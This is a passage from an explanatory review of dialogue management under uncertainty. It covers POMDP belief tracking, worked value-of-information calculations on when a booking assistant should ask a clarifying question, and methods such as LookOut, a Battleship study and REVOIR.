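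Even this small model was too large to solve exactly. An exact solution for a version cut down to seven states took 729 seconds to compute, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for an MDP. Roy and colleagues therefore reduced each belief to its most likely state and its entropy, and planned over those pairs. This took 719 milliseconds on the seven-state version but earned less reward than the exact solution.

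In 100 simulated conversations on the full model, the approximate POMDP manager earned an average of 230.7 points per conversation and an MDP manager earned 49.7. The MDP manager's scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 193.7 against 77.4 for the POMDP manager. The simulation drew its users and recognition errors from the same model that the POMDP manager used for planning, so the result shows what belief tracking gains when the model is exactly right.

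Three people then tried both managers on the robot, in random order and without knowing which was which.

| | Errors per request, POMDP | Errors per request, MDP | Time per request with the POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 5% shorter |
| User 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 34% longer |
| User 3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 15% longer |

The recogniser worked particularly badly for user 2, for whom the POMDP manager took longer but made far fewer errors. It worked best for user 3, and there the two managers earned similar rewards per action, 49.7 and 45.0. This fits the theory, because if recognition were perfect, each request would reveal the user's intention and the two policies would coincide. Three users can't establish much, and Roy and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They also found their manager too cautious, since it kept asking for confirmation until it was certain, and extremely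 sensitive to probabilities and rewards they had set by hand.

*Spoken Dialogue Management as Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2001) added hidden states for the causes of trouble, such as different sources of recognition error. But it still used a single set of probabilities, set by hand, for both what users say and what the recogniser mishears. *Using Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations* (Williams, Poupart and Young, 2005) separated the two by splitting the state into the user's goal, the user's utterance and the dialogue history. Designers could then estimate users' habits from transcripts and recognition errors from tests of the recogniser.

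### The travel task

Williams and colleagues tested their design on the three-city travel system, which has 1,944 states and supplies the payoffs for the booking example. All six possible journeys are equally likely at the start. The system has 16 actions. It can greet the traveller, ask for either city, confirm any of the three cities as origin or destination, issue any of six tickets, or give up. The traveller can then respond in 18 ways, including silence, and the recogniser outputs one of these 18 responses as the system's observation. With a fixed probability, the recogniser makes an error and outputs one of the other 17 at random.

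Besides scoring tickets and questions, Williams and colleagues penalise behaviour that a traveller would find odd or unhelpful. The system loses 3 points for confirming a city that the traveller hasn't mentioned, 5 for giving up, and 100 for greeting the traveller in the middle of the conversation. The discount factor is 0.95.

They used point-based value iteration to find a policy, calculating values only at a sample of beliefs. Their version, called Perseus, collects the sample by running conversations with random actions. At each sampled belief, it calculates the best achievable value and its slope, which together give an estimate for nearby beliefs. Each point therefore supplies one of the straight segments in the plot of value against belief. With 500 points, Perseus found good policies for the travel task.

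The competing MDP manager used the same rewards but kept only one guess for each city. Hand-written rules updated the guesses, for example by erasing a city if the traveller answered "no" when asked to confirm it. The MDP policy chose actions based only on whether each city was unknown, mentioned or confirmed. It had 11 states and 7 actions.

As recognition errors became more frequent, both managers earned less reward, but the POMDP manager's lead over the MDP manager grew. Williams reports a similar advantage over three hand-written managers modelled on commercial practice. Here too, the simulated travellers behaved exactly as the POMDP manager assumed.

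Young and colleagues reproduce a comparison that separates the benefit of tracking the user's goal from the benefit of planning better with it. Three dialogue managers gave tourist information to simulated users over 5,000 conversations at each error rate. The first was hand-written and used only the recogniser's top guess. The second tracked a belief about the user's goal but followed a hand-written policy, and the third tracked a belief and learned its policy. All three did equally well when recognition was good. At higher error rates, the second manager did better than the first, so tracking the goal helped even without automatic planning. The third did better still.

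### How two doubtful recognitions add up

Belief tracking can use evidence that a threshold rule discards. Suppose a system asks which of ten equally likely cities a traveller is leaving from. The traveller says "Boston", and the recogniser outputs Boston with a confidence of 0.35. A system with a threshold of 0.40, the value in one of Williams's examples, rejects this and asks again. The traveller repeats the answer, the recogniser outputs Boston at 0.35 again, and the system rejects it again, so it still has no departure city after two correct recognitions.

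After one answer, a system with a belief gives Boston a probability of 0.35 and spreads the remaining 0.65 over the other nine cities, about 0.072 each. After the second answer, Boston has a weight of 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, while the other nine cities together have 9 × 0.072² ≈ 0.047. Dividing Boston's weight by the total gives a belief of 0.72, and a third answer of the same kind would raise it to 0.93.

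This calculation substitutes the confidence score for the observation model, although they are different probabilities. The score is the probability that the traveller said "Boston", given the recogniser's output, while the belief update uses the probability of that output, given that the traveller said "Boston". By Bayes' rule, the two are proportional if every utterance is equally likely beforehand. Real utterances aren't equally likely, but Williams argues that the error is small because the user action model already accounts for which replies are probable.

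The belief can even end up highest for a city that the recogniser never ranks first. Suppose the recogniser returns a list of guesses, with Austin at 0.5 and Boston at 0.3 after the first answer, and Houston at 0.5 and Boston at 0.3 after the second. Each time, the other eight cities share the remaining 0.2 equally. Multiplying each city's two scores gives 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125 for Austin and for Houston, but 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for Boston. After normalising, the belief in Boston is about 0.75. Williams reports that when the top guess is wrong, the correct answer is further down the list about half the time, so the full list is worth keeping.

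A repeated recognition error can mislead the system. If the recogniser regularly transcribes a traveller's "Austin" as "Boston", the system comes to assign a high probability to the wrong city.

### Tracking a trillion goals

The travel task has six goals, but a practical system has far more. Williams considers a small system that has to collect four pieces of information, called slots, such as two cities, a date and a time. If each slot has 1,000 possible values, there are 1,000⁴ = 10¹² goals and about as many possible utterances. A direct belief update goes through every combination of old goal, new goal, old utterance and new utterance, which takes on the order of 10⁴⁸ steps.

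Young, Schatzmann and colleagues (2007), in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, avoid listing every goal by grouping those that the conversation has not yet distinguished into a partition with a single probability. At the start, their tourist-information system has one partition, which contains everything a visitor might want and has probability 1. When a visitor mentions a bar, the system splits this partition. The system's ontology, a set of rules listing the kinds of venue and their features, gives bars a prior share of 0.4, so the new partition for bars receives 0.4 and the partition for everything else keeps 0.6. The split only divides existing probability. A belief update then shifts probability towards the partitions that best explain what the visitor said.

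Williams illustrates the method with a telephone directory. The system has already assigned a probability close to 1 to the caller wanting someone called Jason. The recogniser then gives the surname as Wilson with confidence 0.6 and Williams with confidence 0.1. Before the call, however, the system rated a request for Jason Williams ten times as likely as one for Jason Wilson. This tenfold difference outweighs the sixfold difference in confidence, so Jason Williams gets a probability of 0.62, whereas a system that took the recogniser's top guess would have dialled Jason Wilson.

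The number of partitions can grow exponentially as a conversation continues, so the program has to merge some of them. In the directory example it may keep only three, so it merges Jason Wilson with every other Jason except Jason Williams and then stores only their combined probability of 0.38.

Partitions also work best when the goal stays fixed. Young, Schatzmann and colleagues ensured this by defining a dialogue as lasting only until one goal is satisfied. Other researchers kept a separate belief for each slot, an approach called factoring. This lets any slot change at any time, but it can lose connections between slots, such as which surnames go with which first names. In 2010, Williams knew of no method that could handle unlimited slot values, changing goals and all the connections between slots at once.

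Even with a manageable belief, a system still needs a policy, and planning over every goal was still infeasible. Systems instead planned in a much smaller summary space. For example, a weather service that covers 1,000 cities can ask for the city, confirm any of 1,000 cities or give any of 1,000 forecasts, which makes 2,001 actions. But at any moment, only the most likely city is worth confirming or giving a forecast for. The policy then needs just three actions, "ask", "confirm" and "give the forecast", and might choose among them using only the probability of the most likely city. When it picks "confirm", another part of the program turns this into "Seattle, is that right?" According to Young and colleagues, a typical system used between 5 and 25 features of the belief, such as this probability, and they were usually chosen by hand.

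Designers could not in general calculate how these features would change from turn to turn, so most systems learned their policies by trial and error. Young, Schatzmann and colleagues started their system with random behaviour. The system gained 20 points for recommending a venue that met all of the visitor's requirements and lost 1 point per turn. Training took around 100,000 conversations, too many to hold with real people, so they used a simulated user.

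They also print a conversation in which the system got about 15% of the user's dialogue acts wrong. The user asks for a restaurant, but the system at first assigns a higher probability to a hotel and twice asks whether the user wants one. As the user keeps repeating "restaurant", the two probabilities become about equal, and the system asks the user to choose. Meanwhile, its estimated probability that the user wants Russian food has been rising. Three turns later, it recommends an expensive Russian restaurant. The system recovered without a procedure written for this situation, although a person would surely have understood the first request.

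### Trials with real callers

Most of these results come from simulations. Young and colleagues report that POMDP systems also did better than hand-written and MDP systems in tests with paid volunteers. But those volunteers were pursuing goals that researchers had assigned, and may not have cared much about reaching them.

The 2010 Spoken Dialog Challenge tested systems on callers with real needs. Carnegie Mellon ran an automated telephone service that gave people in Pittsburgh bus information outside office hours, and it let other research groups run their own systems on it. After students checked that the entries were robust enough for the public, three systems took live calls. One was Carnegie Mellon's own hand-written system, and the other two used POMDPs.

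The analysis fitted a curve for each system, relating the chance of a successful call to the word error rate, roughly the share of words that the recogniser gets wrong. The hand-written system did slightly better at low error rates, and both POMDP systems did better at high ones. High error rates were common at the time, and Young and colleagues put the usual range at 15% to 30% in many real settings, such as cars and public places. The hand-written system had also been refined for a long time, while the POMDP teams had built theirs quickly.

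Elsewhere in the same review, Young and colleagues write that the POMDP systems "consistently outperformed" the baseline, a stronger claim than these curves support. The three systems were also built separately, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from tracking a belief. Still, an advantage that grows as recognition gets worse matches what the travel task and Flo's three users had suggested.

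### What designers still wrote by hand

POMDP dialogue systems still required a good deal of handwork, although Young and colleagues present the POMDP as a way to avoid the work of writing dialogue managers by hand. Developers had to choose the summary features and define the slots and the ontology, and the system could not represent a caller's goal that did not fit those slots and that ontology. Williams says that practitioners set the rewards by trying different values until the resulting policy looked reasonable.

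Designers often wrote the user model by hand too. A designer might assume that someone who wants Chinese food never asks for another cuisine, and that all utterances consistent with the goal are equally likely. Researchers learned a user model from unlabelled conversations for a system with seven states, but the method did not scale well to larger systems.

Designers deliberately wrote some parts of these systems by hand. A bank, for instance, must verify a caller's password before it transfers money, and can't leave this to a learned policy. Several systems therefore combined the policy with a hand-written program, which listed the permitted actions at each turn and let the policy choose among them. Williams reports that this also made training faster and more reliable, because the policy spent less time on pointless actions.

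During the 2010s, neural networks took over much of the tracking. Developers trained them on conversations in which people had labelled the user's goal, and the networks learned to estimate each slot's value directly from the words. Developers no longer needed separate models of the user and the recogniser, but they still had to define the slots. Large language models made the slots optional, since they can work from the transcript and respond to requests that no designer has listed.

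Typed chat also removed speech recognition errors, and handling those errors had given POMDP systems most of their measured advantage. When recognition was good in these experiments, their lead was small or absent, because the simulated users had definite goals and stated them when asked. We can therefore learn little from these results about how much belief tracking would help with an ambiguous typed request like "cancel my booking".

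Williams identified two ideas behind these systems: keeping a probability distribution over possible states, and choosing actions that maximise total reward. Maximising reward over a whole conversation is now an established way to train language models. Explicit distributions are less common, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues keep one over intents that a language model generates. Such distributions also remained in use in robots that people talk to, where mishearing is still a problem. The dialogue system in *iCORPP* (2020) plans over a distribution of possible user meanings, much as Flo did. *A Survey on Dialogue Management in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes another robot dialogue manager that uses a POMDP, with rewards for completing the task and penalties for failures and extra questions, as in the travel task.

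## When is a clarifying question the best action?

Flo, the nursing-home robot, wasted its users' time by asking for confirmation until it was certain, but an assistant that never asks will sometimes cancel the wrong booking. Williams describes a choice between confirming and committing. Confirming makes the information more reliable but prolongs the conversation, and the system must eventually commit to finish the task. Decision theory compares the two by calculating how many points the user's answer to a question is worth.

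### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in reward from acting after an answer rather than before it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues credit the idea to Ronald Howard, who published a paper on it in 1966, and to two Harvard statisticians who had treated it five years earlier. For a question q asked at belief b,

VOI(q) = Σ_o P(o | b, q) · max_a r(b_o, a) − max_a r(b, a)

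Here b_o is the belief after the answer o, and a ranges over the actions that would finish the task, in this case the two cancellations. The first term is the expected reward if the assistant hears the answer and then picks the best action. The second is the expected reward if it picks the best action now, without asking. The assistant should ask the question when the difference exceeds the penalty for asking.

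In the booking example, cancelling the right booking gains 10 points, cancelling the wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 1. If the assistant believes there is a 0.8 probability that the customer means booking A, cancelling A is worth an expected 6 points. If customers always answer "Which booking?" correctly, the assistant will cancel the right one after asking, which is worth 10. The answer is therefore worth 4 points, and asking is worth 9 after subtracting the point lost by asking.

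More generally, if the more likely booking has probability p, the assistant's best guess is wrong with probability 1 − p. A right cancellation scores 20 points more than a wrong one, so a perfect answer is worth 20(1 − p) points on average. This exceeds the 1 point lost by asking when p is below 0.95. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a wrong cancellation lost 90 points, the assistant should ask whenever p is below 0.99. If asking lost 5 points and the other payoffs stayed the same, it should ask only when p is below 0.75.

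Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, call this kind of calculation preposterior analysis, because it evaluates an experiment before anyone has seen the result. For each possible result, the decision maker works out the best action and its value, and then averages these values. The net gain is the value of the information minus its cost, and choosing the experiment with the largest net gain is the same as maximising expected utility. This requires rewards and costs in a common unit, which could be money or, as Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest, patients cured or hours spent on research.

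A customer's patience is harder to measure. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users say how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit carry no penalty. Above it, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1, the value of a perfect final answer, at twice the limit. With a 50-word limit, a question that takes 75 words to answer incurs a penalty of 0.5. The formula is crude, since a short question can still be annoying, but it does penalise questions that need long answers.

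The wording of a question also affects how much it slows the conversation. Williams contrasts the explicit "Are you leaving from Boston?" with the implicit "Ok, Boston. And where to?" The explicit version gets more regular and therefore more reliable answers, but it takes an extra turn. The implicit version lets the traveller object while the conversation moves on.

### Unreliable answers and repeated questions

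Suppose now that each answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. As before, there is a 0.68 chance that the belief in A rises to 0.94, where cancelling A is worth 8.82 points, and a 0.32 chance that it falls to 0.5, where cancelling is worth nothing on average. Asking once and then acting is therefore worth

0.68 × 8.82 + 0.32 × 0 − 1 = 5.0

This is exactly one point less than cancelling A immediately, so the answer itself is worth nothing. Neither answer gives the assistant a reason to change its plan. After "A", it cancels A as planned, and after "B", cancelling A is still no worse than cancelling B.

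A single answer that is right with probability q can change the assistant's choice only if q is greater than p, the probability that the assistant's own guess is right. The answer is then worth 20(q − p) points, so asking exactly one question is worthwhile only if q exceeds p by more than 0.05. If p is 0.8, for example, answers would have to be right more than 85% of the time.

The assistant doesn't have to act after one answer, though. If the customer says "B", it can ask again. The second answer will bring the belief back to 0.8, in favour of whichever booking it names, so from 0.5 the second question is worth 6 − 1 = 5 points. The whole plan is worth

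0.68 × 8.82 + 0.32 × 5 − 1 = 6.6

which is better than cancelling A immediately.

With no limit on the number of questions, the best plan is to keep asking until one of the bookings reaches a belief of 0.94. Let V be the value of this plan at a belief of 0.8. After "A", the assistant stops with 8.82 points. After "B", it pays for another question, and the answer puts it back at 0.8 for one booking or the other, where the plan is again worth V. So

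V = −1 + 0.68 × 8.82 + 0.32 × (V − 1)

and V is 6.88. Continuing past 0.94 would be a mistake, because one more question there lowers the expected total from 8.8 to about 8.0.

| Plan | Chance of cancelling the right booking | Average number of questions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel A immediately | 80% | 0 | 6.00 |
| Ask once, then act | 80% | 1 | 5.00 |
| Ask twice whatever the first answer | 89.6% | 2 | 5.92 |
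| Ask again only after a contrary answer | 89.6% | 1.32 | 6.60 |
| Ask until one booking reaches 0.94 | 94.1% | 1.94 | 6.88 |

The third and fourth plans cancel the right booking equally often. After a first answer of "A", the second answer can't change the decision, so a plan that always asks twice often includes an unnecessary question. Raiffa and Schlaifer distinguish between evaluating an experiment as a whole and evaluating it in steps, where the result of one step determines whether to take the next. A conversation allows the stepwise approach, which in this example is clearly better than acting now, while always asking twice is slightly worse.

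A program that looks only one step ahead misses this. It compares 5.0 with 6.0 and cancels A without asking, which gives up 0.88 points. The program of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues makes the same simplification, because it evaluates a question as if the assistant will act as soon as it has the answer. In this example, its rule would ask at a belief of 0.5 but not at 0.8. They acknowledge that their estimate is myopic and suggest looking several steps ahead as future work. If the other estimates are exact, a one-step rule sometimes asks too little and never too much, because the option of asking again can only add to the value of a first question.

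### When the user can undo a mistake

So far a wrong cancellation has been final. Many sites let a customer restore a booking, at some cost in time or fees. Suppose the customer notices the mistake, tells the assistant, and gets the right booking cancelled in the end, and that the detour costs c points. Cancelling A immediately is then worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − c) = 10 − 0.2c

A perfectly answered question is still worth 9, so acting immediately is better whenever c is below 5. The option to cancel serves the same purpose as a question, but four times out of five the customer has nothing to correct and doesn't have to read or answer anything. If a mistake can't be undone, c is 20, the full difference between the right and the wrong result, and the threshold is 0.95, as before.

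The number of alternatives matters too. If a customer has ten equally likely bookings and the correction names the right one, the assistant will choose wrongly nine times out of ten, so acting first is better only if c is below about 1.1. If the customer only says "not that one" after each mistake, the assistant makes 4.5 wrong cancellations on average before it finds the right booking, and c has to be below about 0.22. A question that lists the bookings is better in nearly all such cases.

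People also have to notice the mistake. Suppose customers who undo it lose only 2 points, but those who don't look at the confirmation lose the full 20. More than five out of six customers must then notice for acting immediately to be better than asking. A customer may well not discover a wrongly cancelled flight until they are at the airport, when it is too late to correct the mistake. An email draft is safer in this respect, because the user sees it before anyone else does.

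Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether their program takes corrections into account, using ambiguous factual questions from a dataset called CondAmbigQA. They compared conversations that ended with the assistant's answer to conversations in which a simulated user could correct a wrong answer. Allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections their program needed, but increased it for every other method they tested. Using a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, their program scored 0.57 out of 1 for correctness with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation. A variant that asks questions to reduce uncertainty scored slightly higher, at 0.58, but needed 6.9. The simulated user was instructed to correct answers that missed its intent, so the result doesn't cover real users who fail to notice a wrong answer.

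### Information gain

That variant uses information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the intent. It measures uncertainty by the entropy H, which in bits is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible intents:

IG(q) = H(b) − Σ_o P(o | b, q) · H(b_o)

A belief of 0.8 in A has an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If customers always answer "Which booking?" correctly, their answer removes all of this uncertainty, so the question's information gain is 0.72 bits.

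Suppose the assistant is also unsure why the customer is cancelling, and thinks changed plans and a cheaper flight are equally likely. The reason is unrelated to which booking they mean. "Why are you cancelling?" has an information gain of 1 bit, so an assistant that maximises information gain asks it first. But the answer leaves the belief about the booking at 0.8, and the assistant cancels A either way. The value of the information is therefore zero, compared with 4 points for "Which booking?" The reason would matter if, for example, the site gave refunds for illness, because the assistant might then act differently depending on the answer.

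The two measures can also differ on how urgent a question is. At a belief of 0.99 in A, only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain. If the wrong cancellation would lose 1,000 points, a perfect answer is still worth about 10 points, because it prevents that mistake one time in a hundred. Information gain doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it is the same whether the mistake would waste a few seconds of the customer's time or ruin their holiday.

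Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. If the reward for acting is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the true intent, the expected reward at a belief b is −H(b), and asking a question that carries no penalty raises the expected reward by exactly the information gain. Maximising information gain therefore makes sense for an assistant whose task is to describe the user's intent as accurately as possible. But most users want something done, and for that the assistant only needs to know the parts of their intent that affect its choice of action.

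Information gain is still useful because it can measure partial progress. When answers are right 80% of the time, one answer to "Which booking?" reduces uncertainty by an average of 0.18 bits, although its one-step value is zero. The table of plans shows that the first question is worth asking, and information gain correctly ranks it above acting. A rule of asking as long as uncertainty exceeds half a bit would reproduce the best plan, since uncertainty is 0.72 bits at a belief of 0.8 and 0.32 bits at 0.94. But the half-bit limit works only for these payoffs. If the customer could undo a mistake for 1 point, the same rule would lead to more questions when acting would be better.

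In the version of the CondAmbigQA test without corrections, using Llama-3.1-8B and the most generous word limits, the program based on the value of information asked 5.6 questions per conversation and scored 0.553 for correctness, while the variant based on information gain asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. The difference in correctness is small, and a language model did the scoring, so the reduction of more than three questions is the stronger finding. The theory also predicts this reduction, since the variant keeps asking after the answers have stopped improving the result.

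### Can free information make the outcome worse?

If asking a question carries no penalty, it seems the assistant should always ask, since a short proof shows that asking can't lower its expected reward. Philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's 1967 paper for this result, but Janina Hosiasson had already proved it in 1931.

Take a fixed action, such as cancelling A. Its expected reward is 20 times the belief in A, minus 10, which is a straight line when plotted against the belief. The beliefs that might follow an answer also average out to the belief before it. In the example, 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8. An assistant that is going to cancel A whatever the customer says therefore expects 6 points with or without the question. If it can choose its action after hearing the answer, it does at least as well:

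Σ_o P(o | b, q) · max_a r(b_o, a) ≥ max_a Σ_o P(o | b, q) · r(b_o, a) = max_a r(b, a)

On the left, the assistant picks the best action for each answer. In the middle, it has to pick one action for all of them, which it could also do on the left, so the left side can't be smaller. The two expressions are equal if one action is best after every answer, as with the question about the reason for cancelling. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, because the best achievable value is convex.

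The proof assumes that the question changes only what the assistant knows. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues state explicitly that the available actions and the reward for each must stay the same. This condition fails if the deadline for a free cancellation passes while the customer is thinking about the answer.

It also assumes that the assistant picks the best available action after the answer. A language model doesn't have a fixed list of actions to choose from and has to write candidates itself, which may be poor. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose rewards span a range D, and each candidate comes within ε of the best possible action with probability at least 1 − δ. If the model writes K independent candidates and picks the best, its expected shortfall is at most

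ε + (D − ε) · δ^K

With a range of 20 points, an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.3, the bound is 6.7 points for one candidate and 2.7 for two. A perfect answer in the booking example is worth 4 points. The bound for two candidates is below 4, so the model is sure to do better on average after a free answer than it could have done before. The bound for one candidate is above 4, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement, although the model may still do better.

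The assistant's probabilities must also be right. The table below changes one assumption at a time while the assistant keeps following the plan of asking again only after a contrary answer. Acting immediately is worth 6.0 in every row.

| What happens | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| Answers are right 80% of the time, independently | 6.60 |
| One customer in twenty leaves after each question | 6.13 |
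| One customer in ten leaves after each question | 5.67 |
| A customer who answers wrongly gives the same wrong answer again | 4.68 |
| Answers are right only 60% of the time | 3.44 |

For customers who leave, the calculation includes the penalty for asking and no further reward. The plan is still slightly better than acting immediately if 5% of customers leave, but worse if 10% do. A perfectly answered question remains worth asking until 30% leave.

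If a customer who answers wrongly would give the same answer again, asking a second time adds no information. The assistant cancels the right booking 80% of the time, the same as if it hadn't asked at all, but asks 1.32 questions on average. Rewording the question might help, because a customer who has mixed up two booking numbers could still recognise the right destination or date.

In the last row, the assistant gives two answers of "B" more weight than they deserve and ends up cancelling the right booking only 74% of the time. Even with no penalty for asking questions, the plan would be worth 4.88 points, less than the 6 points for ignoring the customer's answers altogether. The proof doesn't cover this case because the assistant interprets the answers using probabilities that differ from how often customers actually give them.

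People may also answer differently once they know what the assistant will do with the answer. If the site refunds customers who cancel because of illness, a customer who has found a cheaper flight has a reason to claim to be ill. An assistant that believes such answers can do worse than one that never asks.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

The customer in the booking example has made a request, so the assistant has to respond. A program that offers help without a request can also stay silent. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analyses this choice for LookOut, a program that Horvitz and colleagues built at Microsoft Research to work alongside the email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It then opened the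 calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

Each of these options has one utility if the user wants to schedule something and another if they don't, so its expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability p that they do. Horvitz gives no numbers, but the following ones fit his description.

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't | Expected utility |
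|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |

The program should do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.8, and act when p is above 0.8. When it runs, it can compare p with these two thresholds instead of calculating expected utilities.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the threshold for acting should rise. On a large screen, the window covers less of the user's work, so the threshold can fall. When a user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse than usual, which also lowers the threshold for acting rather than doing nothing.

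Questions also interrupt people. If the user is busy and the utility of asking drops from 0.8 to 0.5 in both columns, asking is not the best action at any value of p. The program should do nothing when p is below 0.56 and act when it is above. An assistant can therefore be very uncertain about what the user wants and still have no good reason to ask.

LookOut let users set the utilities or choose the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a directly chosen threshold still implies a view about utilities. In the booking example, a designer who tells the assistant to act at any belief above 0.8, and who expects perfect answers, is treating the wrong cancellation, compared with the right one, as only five times as bad as asking a question, whereas the payoffs used so far make it twenty times as bad.

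Horvitz also accounts for people not responding. If LookOut asked a question and got no answer, it waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help. To avoid asking too early, it also waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because data from several users showed that they spent more time on these before turning to the calendar.

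If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it could open the calendar at the relevant week and leave the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends that, under uncertainty, a program do less but do it correctly. For an ambiguous "cancel my booking", the travel assistant could open a page showing both bookings, each with its own cancel button. The customer then chooses with one click, and the assistant doesn't risk cancelling the wrong booking.

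The paper presents these ideas as design principles and doesn't report whether the thresholds made LookOut more useful to its users. The calculation also needs a reliable estimate of p. LookOut estimated the probability of a single goal from hundreds of positive and hundreds of negative labelled examples, whereas an assistant that accepts any request has to generate the possible goals itself before assigning them probabilities.

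## How can a language model estimate what a question is worth?

The value of information is an average over all the user's possible intents. A travel site's assistant can look up a customer's bookings and give each one a probability, but nobody can list every intent that a person could express to an assistant that accepts any request. Even "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" may refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of the television versions, and other requests are far more open.

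The usual remedy is to keep a short list of weighted hypotheses, which statisticians call particles, and treat the list as the belief. Uncertainty of Thoughts (Hu et al., 2024), an early method of this kind, uses a set of possibilities in this way. A language model simulates questions and answers several steps ahead, and the program picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. The number of model calls grows quickly with each further step. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that the tasks in Uncertainty of Thoughts have multiple-choice answers, so finding the right possibility completes the task. An assistant that has to write a good answer or cook a breakfast also needs to know how much asking a question would improve its work.

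### A game with known possibilities

The calculation is easiest to follow when a program can generate the hypotheses. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case, using a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. One player, the Captain, tries to sink four ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks a yes/no question of the Spotter, a partner who can see the whole board. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions. There are about a billion legal boards, so the program keeps a weighted sample of them as its belief.

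A language model proposes up to ten questions, such as "Is there a ship in row C?", and a model translates each into a short Python program that computes the answer for any board. Running this program on every sampled board gives p, the weighted share of boards for which the answer is yes. The Captain also allows for an error rate ε of 10% in the Spotter's answers. The information gain of a question is then

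IG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability x. The gain is largest, at 0.53 bits, when half the weight is on boards that give a yes. It falls to 0.21 bits when p is 0.1. After the Spotter answers, the program multiplies the weight of every board that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1, and rescales the total to one.

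When it fires, the program picks the square most likely to contain a ship. To choose between firing and asking, it takes the most informative question and calculates the probability that its best shot would hit after the answer. It asks the question if 95% of that probability is higher than the probability of a hit now.

Grand and colleagues added these parts one at a time to two language models. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

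| What the program adds | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.367 | 0.450 |
| Choice of question | 0.393 | 0.471 |
| Choice of shot | 0.685 | 0.727 |
| Choice of question and shot | 0.741 | 0.753 |
| Both, and the choice between asking and firing | 0.764 | 0.782 |

Better questions alone barely helped Llama-4-Scout. They nearly doubled the information it gained per question, from 0.24 to 0.47 bits, but it couldn't use the answers to choose good shots. Tracking the belief helped much more. A program that asked no questions and always fired at the most likely square scored 0.614, almost the same as the human players' 0.615. This fits the theory, since information is valuable only if the assistant acts on it.

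With all the additions, Llama-4-Scout did better than GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons on the same boards, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. The cost was low because ordinary code updated the belief and chose the shots. That code relies on the game's rules to determine the legal boards and the correct answer on each one, and there are no such rules for what a person might want from an assistant or how they would reply to a question about it.

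### REVOIR step by step

In open conversation, a language model has to supply these missing parts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), requires no training. In the question-answering experiment, the same model answers a separate prompt for each part of the calculation.

The model first lists up to five interpretations of the request. The prompt requires each interpretation to imply a different answer, so the model must merge any that a single answer would satisfy. After each new user message, it can keep, drop or replace interpretations.

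The model then rates how well each interpretation fits the conversation, from 0 to 10, and the program divides each rating by the total to get a weight. Suppose the model rates the 1947 film at 9, the 1994 remake at 6, a 1973 television film at 3, and two rarer interpretations at 1 each. The weights are then 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05.

To estimate the value of answering immediately, the model drafts an answer and rates it against each interpretation. The program converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that names only Edmund Gwenn, who played the part in 1947, might get 1 for the first interpretation and 0 for the others. Its expected reward would then be 0.45, the probability of the first interpretation.

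To estimate the value of asking, the model writes five candidate questions. For each question, it writes the reply a user would give under each of the five interpretations, which makes 25 imagined replies. After each reply, the program updates the weights, and the model drafts a new answer and rates it. The value of a question is the weighted average of these ratings, minus any penalty for long messages. If "Which version do you mean?" always led to a perfect answer and carried no penalty, it would be worth 1. REVOIR would ask it, because 1 is more than 0.45, and then repeat the process with the user's real reply.

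Acting is worth more when users can correct a wrong answer. The program estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the largest weight, or 1 - 0.45 = 0.55 here. It multiplies this by the expected reward of the answer it would give after the correction, minus any penalty for the length of the correction the user has to write and the second answer the user has to read. If the second answer is worth 0.9 and neither message carries a penalty, the value of acting rises from 0.45 to about 0.95, so asking a question first could add little.

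This estimate of the probability of a correction saves many model calls, but it ignores what the draft answer contains. An answer that listed the actors in all the versions would seldom need correcting, yet the program would still put the chance of a correction at 55%. This error overstates the value of acting, and could even put the answer's value above a perfect score.

A more general weakness is that the same model writes the interpretations, the imagined replies and the answers, and also rates the answers, so the real user's reply is the only outside check. If the model has no information about the 1973 television film, its list of interpretations will omit that reading, no imagined user will mention it, and the ratings won't reveal the omission.

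### How REVOIR answered ambiguous questions

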